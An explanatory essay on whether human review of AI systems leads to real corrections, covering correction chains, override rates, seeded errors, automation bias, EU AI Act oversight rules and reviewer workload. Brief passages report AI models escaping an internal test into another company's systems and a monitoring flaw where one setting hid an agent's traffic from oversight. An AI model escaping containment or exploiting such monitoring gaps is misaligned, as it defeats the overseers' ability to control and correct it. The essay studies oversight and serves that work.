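# Whether human review of AI systems changes anything, and what makes it effective

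## From a finding to a changed system

In human review of AI, people examine an AI system, its outputs or its logs to judge whether something should change. Examples include a radiologist checking a program's reading of a brain scan, an engineer opening an alert about a misbehaving software agent, and an outside auditor spending weeks attacking a company's monitoring. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) describe oversight as a guard against the risks that technical safeguards cannot remove, and they judge it by whether it makes harm less likely and less severe.

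A finding is a reviewer's recorded judgement that something is wrong or risky. Even a correct finding changes nothing by itself. Operational controls, such as permissions, filters, thresholds, release gates and off switches, limit what a system does in use. For a finding to matter, somebody usually has to change a control, or the system behind it, and then keep the change in place.

Quality managers distinguish corrections from corrective actions. In *Cause Analysis and Corrective Action*, a guide from the American National Standards Institute, a correction deals with the single instance, such as by reworking the product or running the test again. A corrective action removes the cause so that the fault does not return, and a later check establishes whether it worked. If a customer-service chatbot quotes an expired refund policy, apologising to the customer is a correction. Removing the expired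 document from the chatbot's sources is a corrective action, provided that someone is responsible for it, has a deadline, and tests the chatbot afterwards.

The AI Act uses the term more loosely. Under Article 20, in the European Commission's consolidated text of July 2026, a provider that has reason to think a high-risk system breaks the rules must immediately bring it into line, withdraw it, disable it or recall it. Disabling a system stops the harm even if nobody understands the cause, though the article also requires an investigation of causes when the system presents a risk as the Act defines it. The duty will take effect on 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the class of system, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 20*.

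### Four kinds of review

A person who reviews single decisions can intervene before an output takes effect. Gaube and colleagues give the example of a program that marks suspected bleeding on head scans. A radiologist who disagrees with the program overrides it and changes the report within minutes. This settles the matter for that patient, but the program is unchanged and will make the same mistake again unless the radiologist also reports the pattern to people who can act on it. In the example, these are a governance committee, which can restrict the program to certain patients, and a clinical lead, who can suspend it.

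People review alerts when a system produces far too much for anyone to read. Software monitors the system as it runs and flags what looks wrong, and people examine the flags. AI developers do this with their internal agents, which are programs that carry out long tasks with access to company tools. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) separates three questions about this kind of review: whether the monitors cover the activity that matters, whether they reliably flag harmful behaviour, and whether people then escalate and review the flags properly. The stakes became clear in 2026, when OpenAI models got out of an internal test and broke into the production systems of another company, Hugging Face.

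Developers can have a model reviewed before its release. Much of this review is red teaming, in which testers attack the model to provoke failures. It can lead to a delay, retraining, a new filter, or no release at all, and each of these is a burden for the developer. Late review adds to the burden, because any serious finding then means expensive rework. *Organization Matters* (Ren, Cheon and Li, 2025) reports interviews with 17 people in China who did red teaming or worked closely with it. Eleven said it came after the software was built, and four said it came just before the public launch.

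Finally, outside auditors assess a system or an organisation against stated expectations, and they are independent of whoever built or runs it. In March 2026 METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, sent one staff member to Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, for three weeks to attack part of its agent monitoring. Charnock and colleagues report that, among other flaws, changing a single software setting relabelled an agent's traffic and removed it from monitoring altogether. Only Anthropic could fix this. Outside auditors nearly always depend on someone else to fix what they find, whereas the radiologist can correct the report herself.

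### Five steps and a product

Whatever the kind of review, a fault has to get through five steps before anyone can call it corrected:

1. Someone notices the fault and records a finding.
2. The finding reaches a person with the authority or expertise to deal with it (escalation).
3. That person decides to change something.
4. Someone carries out the change.
5. The change is still in force at some later date, say a year on.

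Give each step a rate, counted only among the faults that got through the step before. So p₃, for example, is the share of *escalated* findings on which somebody decides to act, and not the share of all faults. The share of faults that end up corrected, C, is then

C = p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄ × p₅

The figures in this example are invented. A system has 100 faults. Reviewers notice 60 per cent of them and escalate 70 per cent of those they notice. Managers decide to act on half of what reaches them, engineers carry out 80 per cent of those decisions, and 75 per cent of the changes are still in place at the end of the year. The table also shows the effect of improving a single step.

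| Faults remaining after each step | As it stands | Noticing raised to 90% | Deciding raised to 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noticed | 60 | 90 | 60 |
| Escalated | 42 | 63 | 42 |
| Decided on | 21 | 31.5 | 37.8 |
| Carried out | 16.8 | 25.2 | 30.2 |
| Still in force | 12.6 | 18.9 | 22.7 |

About 13 faults in 100 stay corrected, although every step succeeds at least half the time. Raising the rate of noticing from 60% to 90% multiplies that result by 1.5, to about 19. Raising the rate at the decision step from 50% to 90% multiplies it by 1.8, to about 23. Better deciding therefore helps more, even though more faults are lost at noticing (40, against 21 at the decision). Perfect noticing would still leave 79 of the 100 uncorrected.

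One red teamer told Ren and colleagues that his team, while testing weather-prediction software, had found a back door that let them pause the sensors linked to the AI system. They had also produced fake disaster warnings with some entertaining touches, which the leadership at first thought might work as social media promotion. Once the leaders understood the implications, they became furious and ordered the attacks to stop. The fault had been noticed and escalated, but the leaders stopped the testing instead of deciding to fix it. A repair would probably have failed anyway, because the flaw was in the architecture and the defending team had no means of fixing it. The study cannot establish how common this is, because it draws on seventeen interviews, more than half of them with people who had less than a year's experience of red teaming.

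A straight line of five steps is a simplification. *Can AI be Accountable?* (Kun, 2025) models a similar process as a Markov chain, a set of states with a probability attached to each move between them. The states run from a request for an explanation through response, debate, judgement and sanction to an update of the AI, but some moves go backwards or skip ahead. An inconclusive judgement sends the parties back to debate or to ask for more data, and sometimes the request alone prompts an update. Real findings also skip steps or return to earlier ones. The five-step version leaves these moves out to give an organisation something it can count.

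### Why the rates move together

The formula holds however the rates change, because each rate is conditional on the step before. But the last two columns of the table are based on the doubtful assumption that one rate can rise while the other four stay the same.

Suppose the managers in the example have time to push through at most 21 changes a year. If 60 faults are noticed, 42 reach the managers, who can act on half of them. If 90 are noticed, 63 reach the managers, who can act on only a third. The final figure is still 12.6, the same as before the spending on detection. It could even fall if the additional findings include false alarms, which also take time to read.

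Something similar happened in software security in 2026. AI found the flaws, which were in ordinary software rather than in AI, but people did most of the checking and fixing, and there are figures for that work. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), a progress report from May, says that finding flaws had become so easy that the limit was now how fast people could verify, disclose and patch them. Several maintainers of open-source projects, which often depend on volunteers, told the company they had no capacity left, and some asked it to slow down.

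According to Anthropic's running tally, its models had produced 37,966 candidate flaws by 2 November. Outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 of these and confirmed 6,009 as real. Maintainers had received 5,087 reports, but 3,225 of these were sent without the firms' review and so may include false positives. Maintainers had acknowledged 3,635 reports and patched 629 flaws, about one in eight of those reported. That share will rise because patches take time. Anthropic adds that a released fix may not be widely installed.

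The rate at which findings get fixed also depends a good deal on who has to fix them. Companies using an Anthropic tool on their own code patched over 2,100 flaws in three weeks. Anthropic attributes the difference from open-source projects largely to the companies fixing their own software, whereas open-source reports go to someone else.

Later steps in the chain also affect earlier ones. Another red teamer in the study by Ren and colleagues recalled that on the fifth day of an exercise his boss hinted that the defenders had better win, to avoid trouble later. A tester who has heard that once will presumably look less hard the next time, or write less down, so a low rate of deciding also lowers the rate of noticing. But Kun, drawing on the political scientist Mark Bovens, points out that people who expect a bad verdict often improve their conduct beforehand. In that case a forum known for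 acting on findings would reduce the number of faults to find, an effect that C does not account for.

Better detection may well also change the mix of faults by bringing up deeper ones, like the back door in the weather software, which cost more to fix and meet more resistance. The average rate at which managers decide to act on faults would then fall, even if no manager had become less willing to act.

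### What counts as a consequence

A finding has had a consequence if it led to a changed decision, a changed control, or a reasoned and recorded decision not to act. For example, a bank might grant a loan it had refused, an AI agent might lose write access to a live database, or a named manager might record why the system will not change.

The manager's refusal is included because some correct findings are not worth acting on. Anthropic's count of confirmed flaws includes some that maintainers are unlikely to fix, for example because the faulty code is rarely reachable. Gaube and colleagues also accept that an overseer who has weighed a risk may do nothing, and their template for documenting oversight includes the rationale behind decisions. If the reasons are recorded, a later reader can tell a refusal from neglect and reopen the question when the facts change.

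A recorded refusal still counts as a consequence of the review, even though it leaves the fault in place and adds nothing to C. An organisation that accepted every risk in writing would therefore have a consequence for every finding without having corrected any of them. Its reasons for refusing may also be bad. An engineer at an e-commerce platform told Ren and colleagues that his company put shareholders first and aimed to be the second least compliant in AI safety, because regulators go after the worst. It therefore helps if outsiders can see what happened to each finding. Charnock and colleagues want evaluators to publicly list the recommendations that a developer has not yet addressed, and developers to publish which ones they intend to adopt, with a plan for doing so.

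Counts of reviews held or reports written measure none of the five rates, because they include reviews that found nothing and reports that nobody read. They also don't show how many faults there were, which is the figure one would most like to know. The counts themselves can also be wrong. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* explains that the company lowered its total of reported flaws in November 2026 because many of the reports had turned out to be duplicates.

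Reviews of AI systems often stop at the report. Kun compares his chain with an established seven-stage account of AI audits, which ends with communicating the results and campaigning on them and has no stage for changing the AI. For red teaming, *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) says organisations should track each issue, rank it by risk, mitigate it and verify that the fix has not caused new problems. It describes red teaming without these steps as merely performative. A company that cites its number of audits as reassurance, without fixing what they found, comes close to audit washing, which is the use of an audit to give assurance that its content does not justify.

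One better count comes from the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress and tracks what followed its work on duplication and overlap in government. By March 2026, according to GAO's *Fiscal Year 2027 Performance Plan*, Congress and agencies had fully addressed 1,538 of the 2,148 recommendations and other matters it had raised since 2011, and partially addressed another 124. These figures count responses to what the auditors found, but nobody knows what they missed.

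When people review individual decisions, the misleading number is usually the share of cases with a human sign-off. *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting* (Kasneci and Kasneci, 2026) uses the term "fictional human oversight" for arrangements that look supervised but in which the reviewer can't practically exercise independent judgement. The reviewer may lack time, expertise, evidence, authority or any incentive to object. *LAAF* (2026), a framework for accountability in applications built on language models, makes the same distinction between ceremonial and substantive review. It notes repeated warnings in the literature that reviewers start approving cases routinely when they are overloaded or faced with fluent text.

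Sign-offs alone don't show which is happening. Two reviewers might each approve 98 outputs in 100, one because the system made two errors and the reviewer caught both, the other because the system made 20 and the reviewer missed 18. Their records would look identical. Kasneci and Kasneci therefore want organisations to test whether reviewers are able to review effectively, instead of whether reviews were completed. They suggest measuring the time spent per case, how often reviewers override or escalate, and how many seeded errors (known mistakes planted among the real cases) they catch. Only the seeded errors would reliably separate the two reviewers, because the right answer is known in advance. Kasneci and Kasneci make this proposal in a perspective piece, where they call the indicators illustrative and do not estimate how much human oversight is fictional.

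## Whether reviewers correct individual AI decisions

A person who reviews an AI system's decisions one at a time can correct a mistake before it takes effect or reverse it soon afterwards. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) lists four conditions that such a person has to meet, starting from the view that the main purpose of oversight is to reduce risk.

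The reviewer needs causal power, meaning some action that changes the outcome. For a factory robot, this may be a stop button. For a program that ranks university applicants, it may be enough that staff can ignore the ranking and report the problem to the supplier. A button that does not work gives no power, and neither does a right to object in an office that ignores objections by default. The reviewer also needs epistemic access, which is enough knowledge, though not perfect knowledge, to recognise a risk and know which action would reduce it. They need self-control, the ability to choose an action and carry it through. Someone who watches a fleet of self-driving cars for hours while nothing happens may be unable to stay attentive. Finally, they need fitting intentions. A racist who reviews university admissions could override the program to lower the rank of applicants of colour whom it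 had ranked highly.

Public authorities have run systems in which reviewers lacked one or more of these. The European Data Protection Supervisor's *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) describes several cases. From 2014 to 2019, Polish job centres used an algorithm that sorted unemployed people into three groups, which received different levels of help. Advisers were formally allowed to override it, but they had too much work and too little training and guidance, and some local managers discouraged or even banned overrides because they feared scrutiny from their superiors. Australia's Robodebt scheme compared tax records with welfare recipients' reported income to find overpayments. Staff could in theory stop a wrong debt notice and understood enough to do so, but management rewarded the number of notices, and many employees processed them without checking them properly.

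Sterz and colleagues point out that power, knowledge and self-control together make a person morally responsible for what happens. A reviewer who lacks power or knowledge is therefore not responsible for the errors that get through, but may well be blamed for them. Madeleine Elish calls a person in this position a moral crumple zone, because they absorb the blame and protect the technology's reputation, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the impact of a crash to protect the driver. In 2018 an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona while its safety driver was watching a television programme on her phone. American accident investigators found that her distraction had kept her from acting in time. They also found that Uber's design had not done enough to make sure she was supervising the car, a failure that is easy to overlook when the driver can be blamed.

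The four conditions are hard to apply in advance. A reviewer has sufficient knowledge if they know enough to recognise the risk, and often the only way to find out whether they did is to see whether they caught the errors. Sterz and colleagues defend the vagueness by arguing that different systems need different things, and they leave open how effective oversight has to be.

### What the organisation has to provide

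Most of what a reviewer needs is in the employer's hands. The EDPS asks for stable contracts, fair pay and reasonable hours, and gives content moderation as a bad example: contractors judge violent or abusive material within seconds, often without psychological support. The time a reviewer needs also depends on the question. A glance is enough to confirm that a photograph shows someone driving, but deciding whether it shows a driving offence takes longer. (What happens when cases arrive faster than people can read them is a matter of capacity, which the next section takes up.)

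Reviewers must also be able to override the AI without fearing for their position. If they approve a wrong decision, they can point to the AI's output, but they alone are blamed for overturning a correct one. Sterz and colleagues note that requiring reviewers to explain themselves may make them more attentive, but that requiring a report after every override may lead them to let doubtful outputs stand. An organisation that wants reasons for overrides could also ask for them on a sample of approvals.

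In their framework from the 2025 Dagstuhl seminar, Gaube and colleagues add that oversight has to be assigned deliberately, to people with training and a defined position in the organisation. They also distinguish the ways an assigned reviewer can fail. The relevant information may be missing, or the reviewer may overlook or misread it. A reviewer who understands the problem may still lack the authority, skill or willingness to act, or the only available action may have too many drawbacks. When the group worked through a hiring system with two official overseers, they saw a risk that each would leave the job to the other.

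People without a clear role tend to keep doing their old job. Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025), in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, gave twelve experienced graders 20 minutes to check 82 student answers that an AI had marked, or about 15 seconds an answer. Most started regrading everything by hand, then complained that this was unachievable and saved no effort. On reflection, they preferred to check selected answers, such as those with full marks or none, or those from students who had narrowly failed. Two of the four groups then designed an interface with no accept-or-reject button for single answers, so that reviewers wouldn't slip back into grading.

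One participant, who had concentrated on answers with full marks, felt bad about taking points away from students. Another, who had looked for students the AI might have failed unfairly, had a better experience. The workshops collected experiences and designs rather than error counts, so they can't show which approach finds more mistakes. But if reviewers prefer correcting errors in one direction, they will probably override the AI more often in that direction.

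### Following the machine too readily

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output instead of finding and weighing the evidence oneself. It is most likely when the machine is accurate. If a system is nearly always right, reviewers can reasonably turn their attention to other work, and people learn to be careless when nothing bad happens for a long time. A more accurate system can therefore get worse review, even though its few remaining errors may be difficult to catch.

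The EDPS describes an experiment published in *Radiology* in 2023, in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with classifications suggested by an AI. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell significantly among both beginners and experienced radiologists. Explanations do not always prevent this. In a 2021 experiment by Jacobs and colleagues, which the EDPS also reports, 220 clinicians chose antidepressants for patients described in vignettes. They made significantly worse choices when a wrong recommendation came with a limited but easily understood explanation.

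Warning people about the bias does not seem to help much. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026), a paper on AI in software security, cites research by Parasuraman and Manzey in which the bias affected both experts and novices and persisted despite training and instruction. People became vigilant again when the machine's reliability varied. The EDPS cites a study in which training did help, but those trainees experienced actual failures of the system. The two results are compatible if people become vigilant by catching the machine's errors themselves rather than by being warned that it might be wrong.

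Another remedy is to have reviewers record their own judgement before they see the AI's. A judge who has already seen a defendant's high risk score tends to notice information that fits it. Sterz and colleagues report that making people think first partly counters this effect but makes them like the system less. It also takes longer because reviewers do the whole task themselves, and organisations often buy the system to save that time.

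### Reviewers with preferences of their own

People also reject good advice, and their rejections follow a pattern. The largest experiment covered here, from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, involved 1,411 human-resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, 2024). Each professional saw 12 pairs of applicants for a job or a loan and chose one from each pair. The applicants were real people who had earlier added up numbers against the clock and played a game in which they could repay a loan or keep the money. The professionals' pay depended on how one of their chosen applicants had done.

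The researchers assigned 460 professionals to decide alone, 477 to work with a "generic" AI that took gender and nationality into account, and 474 to work with a "fair" AI that did not. They told participants which AI they had, and warned those with the generic AI that relying on it might lead them to discriminate. The generic AI strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans.

Professionals who decided alone favoured women over otherwise similar men, and Germans over Italians. With the fair AI, the gender gap disappeared but the nationality bias did not. With the generic AI, participants favoured men over women and still favoured Germans over Italians, so the AI's bias affected their decisions despite the warning. But even when the AI rated one applicant two grades above the other, participants chose that applicant only about 55 per cent of the time, compared with the 50 per cent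 expected by chance. They followed the fair AI no more often than the generic one. Most would have earned more by following either AI every time.

Gaudeul and colleagues conclude that participants overrode the fair AI partly to suit their own discriminatory preferences. The data support a slightly weaker claim, because the preferences participants had stated beforehand predicted their choices equally strongly with the fair AI, the generic AI and no AI. The fair AI therefore neither increased nor reduced the influence of those preferences. In follow-up interviews with 13 participants, people put their company's interests above their own view of fairness when the two conflicted, and asked for better guidance on when to override the AI.

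An important limit of the experiment is that reviewers saw exactly the same facts about each applicant as the AI did. It therefore did not test what may be the best reason for having a human reviewer, which is that a person can find out things the AI has no record of. Many of the interviewed professionals saw their value in judging an applicant's particular situation. *The Human in the Loop in automated credit lending* (2025), from the Berlin research institute HIIG, makes a similar case for credit decisions, where real circumstances are often too complicated for the model. The experiment does show that professionals did not improve on the AI's advice when they had no additional information.

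### What the override rate leaves out

The override rate is the share of machine outputs that reviewers change or reject. Organisations can read it from their logs, and auditors often ask about it. According to the EDPS, an external audit of VioGén, a Spanish system that assesses the risk of domestic violence, found that police officers had followed the system's recommendation in 95 per cent of cases. Careful or careless review could equally have produced this figure, as with the two identical approval records in the previous section.

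A higher override rate would not prove that review reduces errors either. Suppose an AI system makes 10,000 yes-or-no decisions and gets 500 wrong. Reviewers override 200 of the decisions, or 2 per cent, and half of these overrides are right. They have corrected 100 wrong decisions and reversed 100 correct ones. The total number of errors is still 500, even though the 200 overrides in the log look like evidence that review is working.

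Other reviewers could produce the same override rate with quite different results (all figures are invented):

| Reviewer | Wrong decisions corrected | Correct decisions spoiled | Decisions still wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 190 | 10 | 320 |
| Right half the time | 100 | 100 | 500 |
| Overrides at random | 10 | 190 | 680 |

The random reviewer does so badly because only one decision in 20 is wrong to begin with, so that 19 out of 20 random overrides hit a correct one. In general, with E errors, O overrides and a share q of overrides that are right,

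errors left = E − qO + (1 − q)O = E − (2q − 1)O

Review reduces the number of errors only if q, the share of overrides that are correct, is above one half. But the two kinds of error often do unequal harm. If a correct override prevents harm a and a wrong one causes harm b, overriding reduces harm on average when q is greater than b/(a + b). For example, if a missed bleed on a brain scan is nine times as bad as a false alarm, a radiologist who overrides the AI to report a bleed prevents as much harm as they cause if they are right one time in ten.

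The number of errors also doesn't show who is affected by them. In the middle row of the table, reviewers correct wrong decisions for 100 people but introduce them for 100 others, so the total stays the same. If reviewers have preferences like those in the hiring experiment, the two groups may well differ by gender or nationality.

A low override rate can reveal that review is failing, although no rate can show that it is working. Ghanem suggests comparing the override rate with the machine's measured error rate, because a reviewer who never overrides a machine known to make mistakes is not reviewing. In the example, 200 overrides could have corrected at most 200 of the 500 errors, however well the reviewers chose.

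### Seeded errors

Deliberately planted errors can show whether reviewers tell wrong decisions from right ones. Security checkpoints already use a version of this called Threat Image Projection. Fictional threats appear in X-ray images at unpredictable moments, and the screener learns immediately whether they caught or missed one. The EDPS recommends the technique mainly to keep people alert, but it also gives a catch rate, the share of planted errors that a reviewer finds.

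A reviewer who overrides everything would catch every error, so the test also needs cases known to be correct, which Ghanem's proposal includes. Suppose that each reviewer in the table gets 100 seeded errors and 1,000 verified correct decisions. The careful reviewer would override about 38 of the errors and one correct decision. The one who is right half the time would override about 20 errors and 11 correct decisions. The random one would override 2 errors and 20 correct decisions, or 2 per cent of each group, which is no better than chance. The test clearly distinguishes the three reviewers, even though they have the same override rate in the table.

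Estimating how often a reviewer catches wrong AI decisions takes a fair number of planted ones. If a reviewer catches 20 out of 100, the true rate could easily be anything from about 13 to 29 per cent. The organisation also has to make sure that no planted decision takes effect on a real person.

A more serious difficulty is that seeds may be easier to spot than the machine's own mistakes. Ghanem's paper explains why, using a model that Eckhardt and Lee devised in 1985 for software that several teams had written independently. Let b be the chance that the machine gets a given case wrong, and t the chance that the reviewer misses the error if there is one. Both vary from case to case. Averaged over all cases, the share in which an error escapes is

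E[b × t] = E[b] × E[t] + Cov(b, t)

Here E means the average, and the covariance at the end is positive when cases that are hard for the machine are also hard for the reviewer.

Suppose that half of the 10,000 cases are easy and half are hard. The machine errs on 1 per cent of the easy cases and 9 per cent of the hard ones, making 50 easy errors and 450 hard ones. The reviewer misses 10 per cent of the errors in easy cases and 90 per cent of those in hard cases. If the organisation spreads its seeded errors evenly between easy and hard cases, the reviewer will catch half of them, and the organisation would expect 250 of the machine's 500 errors to get through. In fact 410 get through, 5 easy and 405 hard, so the reviewer catches only 18 per cent of the machine's errors.

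Ghanem would measure this gap by dividing the miss rate on the machine's own errors by the miss rate on the seeds. Here the ratio is 82/50, or 1.64. A ratio of 1 would mean that reviewers miss both kinds of error equally often. To find the miss rate on the machine's own errors, someone has to decide a sample of real cases again without seeing the machine's answers. An easier improvement is to take the seeds from mistakes the machine has actually made. Ghanem expects the ratio to be higher when reviewers see the machine's answer before forming their own, because they adopt its assumptions, but he offers this as a hypothesis and reports no new experiment.

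### What Article 14 requires

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act says that providers must design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use, with the aim of preventing or minimising risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. In the text of 2024, which Sterz and colleagues quote, the people in charge of oversight must be able, as far as is appropriate and proportionate, to:

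- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for anomalies
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- intervene, or bring the system to a halt in a safe state

Article 26 also requires the organisations that use these systems to give their overseers the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

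Most of the list corresponds to two of the four conditions, power and knowledge. It doesn't require overseers to understand the system's input, although without knowing the input they will often be unable to judge the output. It also leaves out intentions, except insofar as the Act's penalties encourage people to behave well. Sterz and colleagues find it odd that the list singles out automation bias from the many psychological effects that matter. Given the evidence on instruction, awareness of the bias looks like a weak defence against it. Technical standards and court rulings will have to define what counts as effective. As it stands, a provider could tick off all five items without knowing what share of errors its customers' reviewers catch.

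Nobody has to comply with Article 14 of the EU AI Act yet, because *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), dated 8 July, delayed parts of the Act. According to *EU AI Act Amendments Enter into Force*, a summary by the law firm Steptoe, the delay covers Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III, which include Article 14. Like Article 20, Article 14 will therefore apply from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses in Annex III, such as recruitment and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to products in Annex I, such as medical devices. The guide *Digital Omnibus on AI* puts the postponements at 16 and 12 months.

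### Whether oversight rules legitimise bad systems

Ben Green's 2022 paper, *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, examined 41 policy documents from around the world and argued that requiring human oversight can do harm. According to Sterz and colleagues, his argument starts from the lack of evidence that people can reliably do what the policies require. People follow wrong outputs and override right ones, and the remedies researchers have tried, such as training and confidence scores, work inconsistently. If so, the requirement makes a flawed system look acceptable without making it safer. Green wants institutions to take more responsibility, and to have evidence that people can oversee a system before relying on it.

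Organisations often buy AI systems because they expect them to decide better than people do, yet they then appoint people to catch the systems' mistakes. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge noticed this tension in industrial automation in 1983.

According to the EDPS, the legitimising effect can arise when organisations that count on a human check put less effort into testing the system. The EDPS says this happened with IBM's Watson for Oncology, whose providers assumed that doctors would catch unsafe treatment recommendations. Many of the doctors lacked the time or the understanding to challenge the system. Organisations may also believe that a decision no longer counts as automated once an employee signs it. Where staff rely heavily on a system's recommendations, the EDPS says the organisation should treat the system as if it were making the decisions by itself.

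Sterz and colleagues reply that the evidence is mixed rather than negative, and that it is too early to dismiss oversight when few people have said what would make it effective. They cite studies in which operators did catch a machine's errors, including one by De-Arteaga and colleagues (2020) on decisions made with erroneous algorithmic scores. They also describe a design in which the machine produces a set of answers that contains the right one with a guaranteed probability. If the set has only one answer, it is accepted automatically. Otherwise, a person chooses from the set. This design has made decisions more accurate on certain tasks, but it does little to correct errors the machine makes with confidence, because no person sees those cases.

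The legal scholar Johann Laux accepts more of Green's criticism and proposes designing institutions around distrust of the reviewers. Organisations would have to justify using a system in a detailed report, rotate the people who supervise it, have several of them decide together, test how well the oversight works, and publish the results. People affected could go to court. The EDPS recommends this approach among others, but cautions that it may fail where the organisation's own norms are biased. The EDPS also accepts Green's main point for the worst cases. It says that a system that is scientifically unsound or violates fundamental rights, such as emotion recognition in recruitment, should be rejected because no reviewer can repair it.

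The remaining dispute is mostly about what to do with a system that is useful but makes mistakes. An agency can meet Green's demand for evidence by running a seeded test during a pilot, before the system makes any decisions. If reviewers catch 18 per cent of the real errors, as in the example above, about 410 wrong decisions in every 10,000 will reach the public, plus any correct decisions that reviewers wrongly change. The agency then has to decide whether to use a system with that error rate, and it can't settle the question by saying that a human checks every case.

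## Reviewer capacity and workload

An organisation that promises a human check on every case needs enough people to do the checking. The number depends on how many cases arrive in a day (λ) and how many one reviewer can finish in a day (μ). With c reviewers, the utilisation is

ρ = λ / (c × μ)

Workload (ρ) is the incoming work as a share of what the reviewers can do. When ρ is above 1, cases arrive faster than reviewers can finish them, and the backlog grows.

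Suppose a monitoring system raises 600 alerts a day and each takes 8 minutes to review. A reviewer who has 6 hours a day for this work, after meetings and breaks, finishes 45 alerts, so the organisation needs 14 reviewers (600 / 45 = 13.3). With only 12, the workload is 1.11 times the team's capacity (ρ = 1.11). They finish 540 alerts a day, so the backlog grows by 60 a day and reaches 1,800 after 30 days. If they review alerts in order of arrival, each new one now waits more than three days. Adding two reviewers would stop the growth, but the team could clear only 30 old alerts a day and would need another 60 days to catch up.

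A team that can only just keep up still has delays, because alerts don't arrive evenly. The waits in this table come from a queueing model in which alerts arrive at random during the hours reviewers work and some take much longer to review than others (Poisson arrivals and exponential review times).

| Reviewers on duty | Utilisation | Average wait before review starts |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 111% | Keeps growing |
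| 14 | 95% | 10 minutes |
| 15 | 89% | 3 minutes |
| 16 | 83% | 1 minute |

Having more reviewers than a normal day requires helps a team recover from a surge in alerts. Suppose each reviewer can check 45 alerts a day and 600 usually arrive, so 14 reviewers are enough. If 900 arrive in one day, a team of 14 ends it with 270 left over and takes nine more days to clear them, while a team of 16 clears its backlog in a day and a half.

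These figures also count only the people on duty. If alerts arrive seven days a week and each reviewer works five, keeping 14 on duty takes 20 employees, without allowing for sick leave. Covering nights takes even more staff. OpenAI's job advertisement for a *Global Safety Response Operations Analyst* describes a team that covers the company's highest-priority safety cases around the clock. Staffing one position around the clock takes 168 hours a week, or more than four full-time jobs.

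An overloaded team may have no backlog, because reviewers can keep up by spending less time on each alert. Twelve reviewers can clear 600 alerts a day at 7.2 minutes each, and six can clear them at 3.6 minutes each. The queue is empty every evening in both cases, so the loss shows up only in the share of real problems that reviewers catch, which few organisations measure. Managers can also shorten the queue by making the detector less sensitive, but then nobody reviews the harmful sessions that fall just below the new threshold.

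### Rare harms and false alarms

Even a good detector will mostly raise false alarms if the harm it looks for is rare. Take a million sessions, 100 of them harmful, and a detector that catches 90 per cent of the harmful ones and wrongly flags 0.1 per cent of the rest. It raises 90 correct alerts and about 1,000 false ones. Alert precision, the share of alerts that turn out to be real problems, is therefore 90 out of 1,090, or 8 per cent. In general,

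precision = πs / (πs + (1 − π)f)

where π is the share of sessions that are harmful, s the share of those that the detector catches, and f the share of harmless sessions that it wrongly flags.

Reviewing the 1,090 alerts at 8 minutes each takes about 145 hours, or just over an hour and a half for every harmful session found. A detector that caught all 100 harmful sessions would raise precision only to 9 per cent. For half of the alerts to be correct, the detector would have to wrongly flag about one harmless session in 11,000 instead of one in 1,000.

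Hospital staff have long received mostly useless warnings. *Overriding of Drug Safety Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (van der Sijs, Aarts and colleagues, 2006) reviewed earlier studies and found that clinicians overrode 49 to 96 per cent of drug-safety alerts. Many of those overrides were probably correct, so the figures don't establish that receiving many alerts makes people ignore good ones.

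*Effects of Workload, Work Complexity, and Repeated Alerts on Alert Fatigue in a Clinical Decision Support System* (Ancker, Edwards and colleagues, 2017) covers 112 primary-care clinicians. The likelihood that a clinician accepted a reminder fell by 30 per cent with each additional reminder in the same patient visit, and by 10 per cent with each five-percentage-point rise in the share of reminders that were repeats. The researchers observed ordinary practice and did not assign reminders at random. Patients who trigger many reminders tend to be sicker, which gives doctors other reasons to pass over some reminders.

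Even in a laboratory, people miss more targets when targets are rare. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches*, had volunteers look for target objects in images resembling luggage scans. The volunteers missed 7 per cent of the targets when half of the images contained one, and 30 per cent when one image in 100 did. When 8 per cent of alerts are real, a reviewer works between those two conditions. The reviewer will therefore wrongly close the alerts for some of the 90 harmful sessions that the detector caught.

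In computer security, a better detector would not always help. *99% False Positives* (Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic, 2022), a survey and interview study of security analysts, found that many alarms the analysts dismissed were technically accurate. The tool had detected what it was built to detect, but the activity had a legitimate explanation, such as an administrator doing maintenance. Alerts about AI agents are likely to have the same problem. An agent that opens a file of passwords may be stealing them or doing what an engineer asked, and a reviewer who can't see the engineer's request has to find out which. Showing reviewers that context alongside the alert could save more of the 8 minutes than a more accurate detector would.

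### The people who read flagged ChatGPT conversations

Reviewers also see only the kinds of problem that detectors look for. While some ChatGPT users were developing delusions, OpenAI's investigations team was looking for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation material. It was not yet searching conversations for signs of self-harm or psychological distress, according to Khaleej Times' *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a reprint of a *New York Times* article from November 2025. Adding reviewers without widening the search would have turned up more fraud rather than more users in distress.

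OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (August 2025) says that when the company's systems detect a user planning to harm other people, they send the conversation to a small team that knows the usage policies and can ban the account or refer the case to the police. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a "tiny group" that searches through millions of messages and cannot keep up with the disturbing content.

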